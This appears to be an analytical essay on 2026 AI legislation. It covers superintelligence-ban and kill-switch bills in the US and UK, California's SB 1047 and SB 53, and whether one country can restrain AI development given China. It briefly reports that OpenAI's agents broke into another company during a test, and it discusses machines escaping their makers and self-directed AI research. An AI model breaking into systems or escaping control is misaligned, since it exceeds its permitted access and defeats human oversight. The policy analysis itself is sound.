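The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a total, not a speed. LineShine, the fastest computer on the TOP500 list, would take about 53 days to reach it at its measured speed. Legislators based the threshold on computing because computing is easier to measure than intelligence. It is a rough guide to a model's capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

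Britain has no comparable law. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, published a year later. When asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister instead told the Lords about a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

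By contrast, the American government has ruled out mandatory licences for new models in Executive Order 14409, though the order includes some national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The licensing plans that Sam Altman and RAND promoted in 2023 therefore affected policy only in that the administration rejected them.

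Yet Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, recounts in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that the same government's Commerce Department used an export law to keep two Anthropic models from the public for a time because it was so worried about their hacking abilities. This is the nearest any American authority has come to limiting AI for being too capable, but the law was meant for foreign sales, and Congress had never debated whether officials should have such a power.

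### The bills on superintelligence

Three bills introduced in 2026 would go further than any of these rules. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who, at the 2025 House hearing, had asked about AI that does its own research. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright, as would one from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. The British details in the table come from *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of Sobel's bill by the campaign group ControlAI.

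| | Sanders and Casar | Lieu and Moran | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 23 and 24 September | 23 July | 8 September |
| Systems covered | AI that surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that cost over $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million the previous year | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
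| Main measures | Permanent ban. Pause on all advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Companies must be able to shut systems down. The government may order them to | Permanent ban. Controls on computing power and on dangerous skills |
| Highest penalty | 20 years in prison | $20 million a day | Life in prison |
| Early December | In committee | In committee | Opposed by the government, not law |

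Sanders announced his bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

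The pause would affect companies long before the ban did. It would cover any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the level at which the European rules start to require tests. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Read literally, this might stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour. A president who disliked AI could also prolong the pause by hiring slowly.

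The ban depends on a definition that officials would struggle to apply. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that someone has to decide when a system has surpassed people in "most" fields. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model might already qualify as AGI. If he was right, the next model could be illegal, but under a stricter reading the ban might not apply for decades.

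ControlAI's draft avoids this problem by not mentioning intelligence. It would prohibit systems based on what they could do to the state, so it would allow a brilliant but harmless machine but not a less intelligent one that could defeat the police. Because nobody can safely test whether a machine can overpower an army, the draft also covers what it calls precursors. Ministers would have to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and require developers to avoid improving their systems' skills in hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology.

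The proposal would make automated AI research a crime in itself. Research would count as automated if an AI system shaped its aims or methods and no person had approved them before each main stage. Companies could not leave an AI to design its own successor, though programmers could still use AI to write code. No other proposal deals so directly with Good's intelligence explosion. It would be very unpopular with companies whose models already write much of their code.

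Lieu and Moran's bill is far more modest, and it may not cover the kind of event that prompted it. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies to systems companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The revenue requirement also seems to exempt a new model until it has been on sale for a year. These faults are easy to correct, but they matter because the most dangerous period may well be before a company sells a model.

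All three bills have poor prospects. American bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January 2027. Lieu hoped to pass his bill before then, while Sanders planned to reintroduce his afterwards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat's vote, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

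A law on disclosure is more likely. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bipartisan bill to require companies to report incidents, and to disclose and audit work in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement. The government would then know that an intelligence explosion might be starting, but the bill would not forbid one.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that the government was considering narrower measures on national security. The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but bills from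 individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Lord Holmes had introduced a broader AI bill weeks after the Bletchley summit, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

### How California got its law

In California, a public argument about catastrophic AI led to a binding rule. In February 2024, nine months after the extinction statement, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill the Center for AI Safety had helped draft. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the same figure Lieu later used, and required their developers to be able to shut them down.

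Most of the large companies objected, and Wiener weakened the bill that August. Polls conducted for its supporters found large majorities in favour, while one conducted for the state's chamber of commerce found more people opposed than in favour. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing among other things that a law about the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

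Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on similar ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish how they assess catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but they do not have to maintain an off switch.

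Public opinion could have mattered most when the legislature voted on SB 1047, since members may have thought voters wanted it. But if the supporters' polls were right, Newsom vetoed a popular bill. Before he signed the second bill, he received a report from experts, and the bill became one that at least one leading company could support. Experts shaped the contents of the law, and the companies' objections limited how far it went. There might not have been a second bill without the attention the first attracted. Voters may have kept the subject under discussion, but there is no sign that they influenced any particular clause.

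California has since added two laws about who checks the companies, neither of which requires an off switch. One has the state designate independent organisations to assess new models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### Experts, events and voters

Andy Burnham's change of mind had similar causes. AI seemed a minor issue for him when he took office in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* In September his government rejected Sobel's bill, and a poll found that about half of British adults favoured a pause. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to halt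 unsafe development. The committee wanted a new regulator that could pause high-risk training.

Then a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

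The opinion polls had not changed his position in September, so the letter and the attack are better explanations for what changed by November. But voters may have had an indirect effect, because a prime minister has more reason to respond to an attack if the public is already frightened. The institute grew out of the 2023 summit, which produced no law but left behind officials who could warn a later prime minister with some authority.

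The attack was weak evidence of losing control of AI. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were. People using AI to break into a ministry is a different problem from a machine escaping its makers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's four proposed principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. They cover both problems, but they are not yet rules, and none of them prohibits superintelligence.

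The Jakarta Post argues that politicians accept greater economic costs once they see AI as a national security issue. Burnham's reaction fits this, although he has not imposed any costs yet. If this is right, O'Shaughnessy's worry about decisions moving into closed security forums becomes more serious, because public opinion could lose influence just as governments become willing to act.

Voters affected decisions about data centres far more directly. On 3 November 2026 Americans passed binding local measures to restrict them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than 40, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports about 33 out of 45. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills and noise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after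 Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is much stronger evidence that AI affects elections than any pre-election poll. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the result cannot show how many voters were thinking of superintelligence.

### Whether one country can stop it

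Opponents of these bills say that a national parliament cannot stop a technology that other countries are developing. The Spectator's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026) compared the Lords' interest in the subject to Caligula declaring war on Neptune. The columnist noted that Britain's AI plan was to cost about £2 billion over four years, while China had reportedly invested $48 billion in one year. He thought even Britain, the United States and China together could not prevent superintelligence.

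The spending figures show that Britain is unlikely to build the most advanced AI, but it could still ban companies from building it on British territory. A ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American owner could move the work abroad. If it did, Britain would lose jobs without making the world safer.

Sobel and ControlAI accept that a British law is not enough. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes such a law as a first step towards an international agreement. They want Burnham to seek that agreement while Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Lord Hunt's example of the chemical weapons treaty, which more than 98% of countries have ratified according to the debate in Westminster Brief, shows that countries sometimes give up a dangerous technology. It is weaker evidence that they would give up superintelligence,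 because most governments had little to gain from chemical weapons, while many expect AI to make them richer.

The columnist's prediction about the three countries acting together is his least convincing claim. Those countries control most of the chips and data centres that training requires, so they could probably delay superintelligence for years if they wanted to. Even a temporary delay would help if researchers used it to learn how to control such machines. His half-joking suggestion that AI systems form a club and punish members who misbehave would depend on machines that he thinks people could not control.

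The futility argument is also much weaker in Washington than in London, because most of the leading companies are American and Congress could stop a large share of the work by itself. The difficult question for Congress is what China would do next.

### Whether restraint would help China

The Trump administration treats AI as a race with China, and critics of a pause say it would weaken American competitiveness. They have a good argument against the Sanders and Casar bill in particular. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill calls for international agreements, but the pause on American companies would not wait for China to sign one. If China kept developing AI for two years, it might gain military and economic advantages that the United States could not easily recover.

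Whether a government should race to build a superintelligence depends largely on whether anyone could control it. Coming second could be disastrous if the builder could control it, but if nobody could, coming first would bring no advantage, and China would have as much reason to stop as the United States. Nobody knows which is true, so a government has to weigh both dangers.

Chinese leaders say they share some of the concern. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who criticised "fearmongering" in reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Neither remark is an offer to stop. The remarks give American negotiators a reason to ask China to stop, but not to assume that it would agree.

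The United States could also slow China down while it slowed itself. Export controls on advanced chips are the most direct legal limits on computing capacity that any government has imposed, though they restrict a rival's computers, not its own. One bill before Congress would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department had to issue a new rule because Chinese developers were getting around the controls by renting restricted chips in other countries.

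The administration argues that a pause would risk a dangerous Chinese lead, but it has not acted consistently on that argument. Its concern should have made it reluctant to approve chip sales to China. Yet in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau and her colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped its shipments.

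Fear of China is also a poor objection to the more modest bills, because keeping an off switch or reporting an incident would hardly slow a company that spends billions on training. A treaty limiting training itself would be much harder to design. Inspectors could find large data centres and count their chips, but would struggle to tell whether the chips were training a forbidden system or running permitted ones. Each side would need to trust the inspections enough to stop, and a secret advance in software might let one side cheat with fewer chips.

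Burnham hopes to secure an agreement called the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The United States and China are both G20 members, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Without American support, a compact would not bind most of the companies closest to building a superintelligence.
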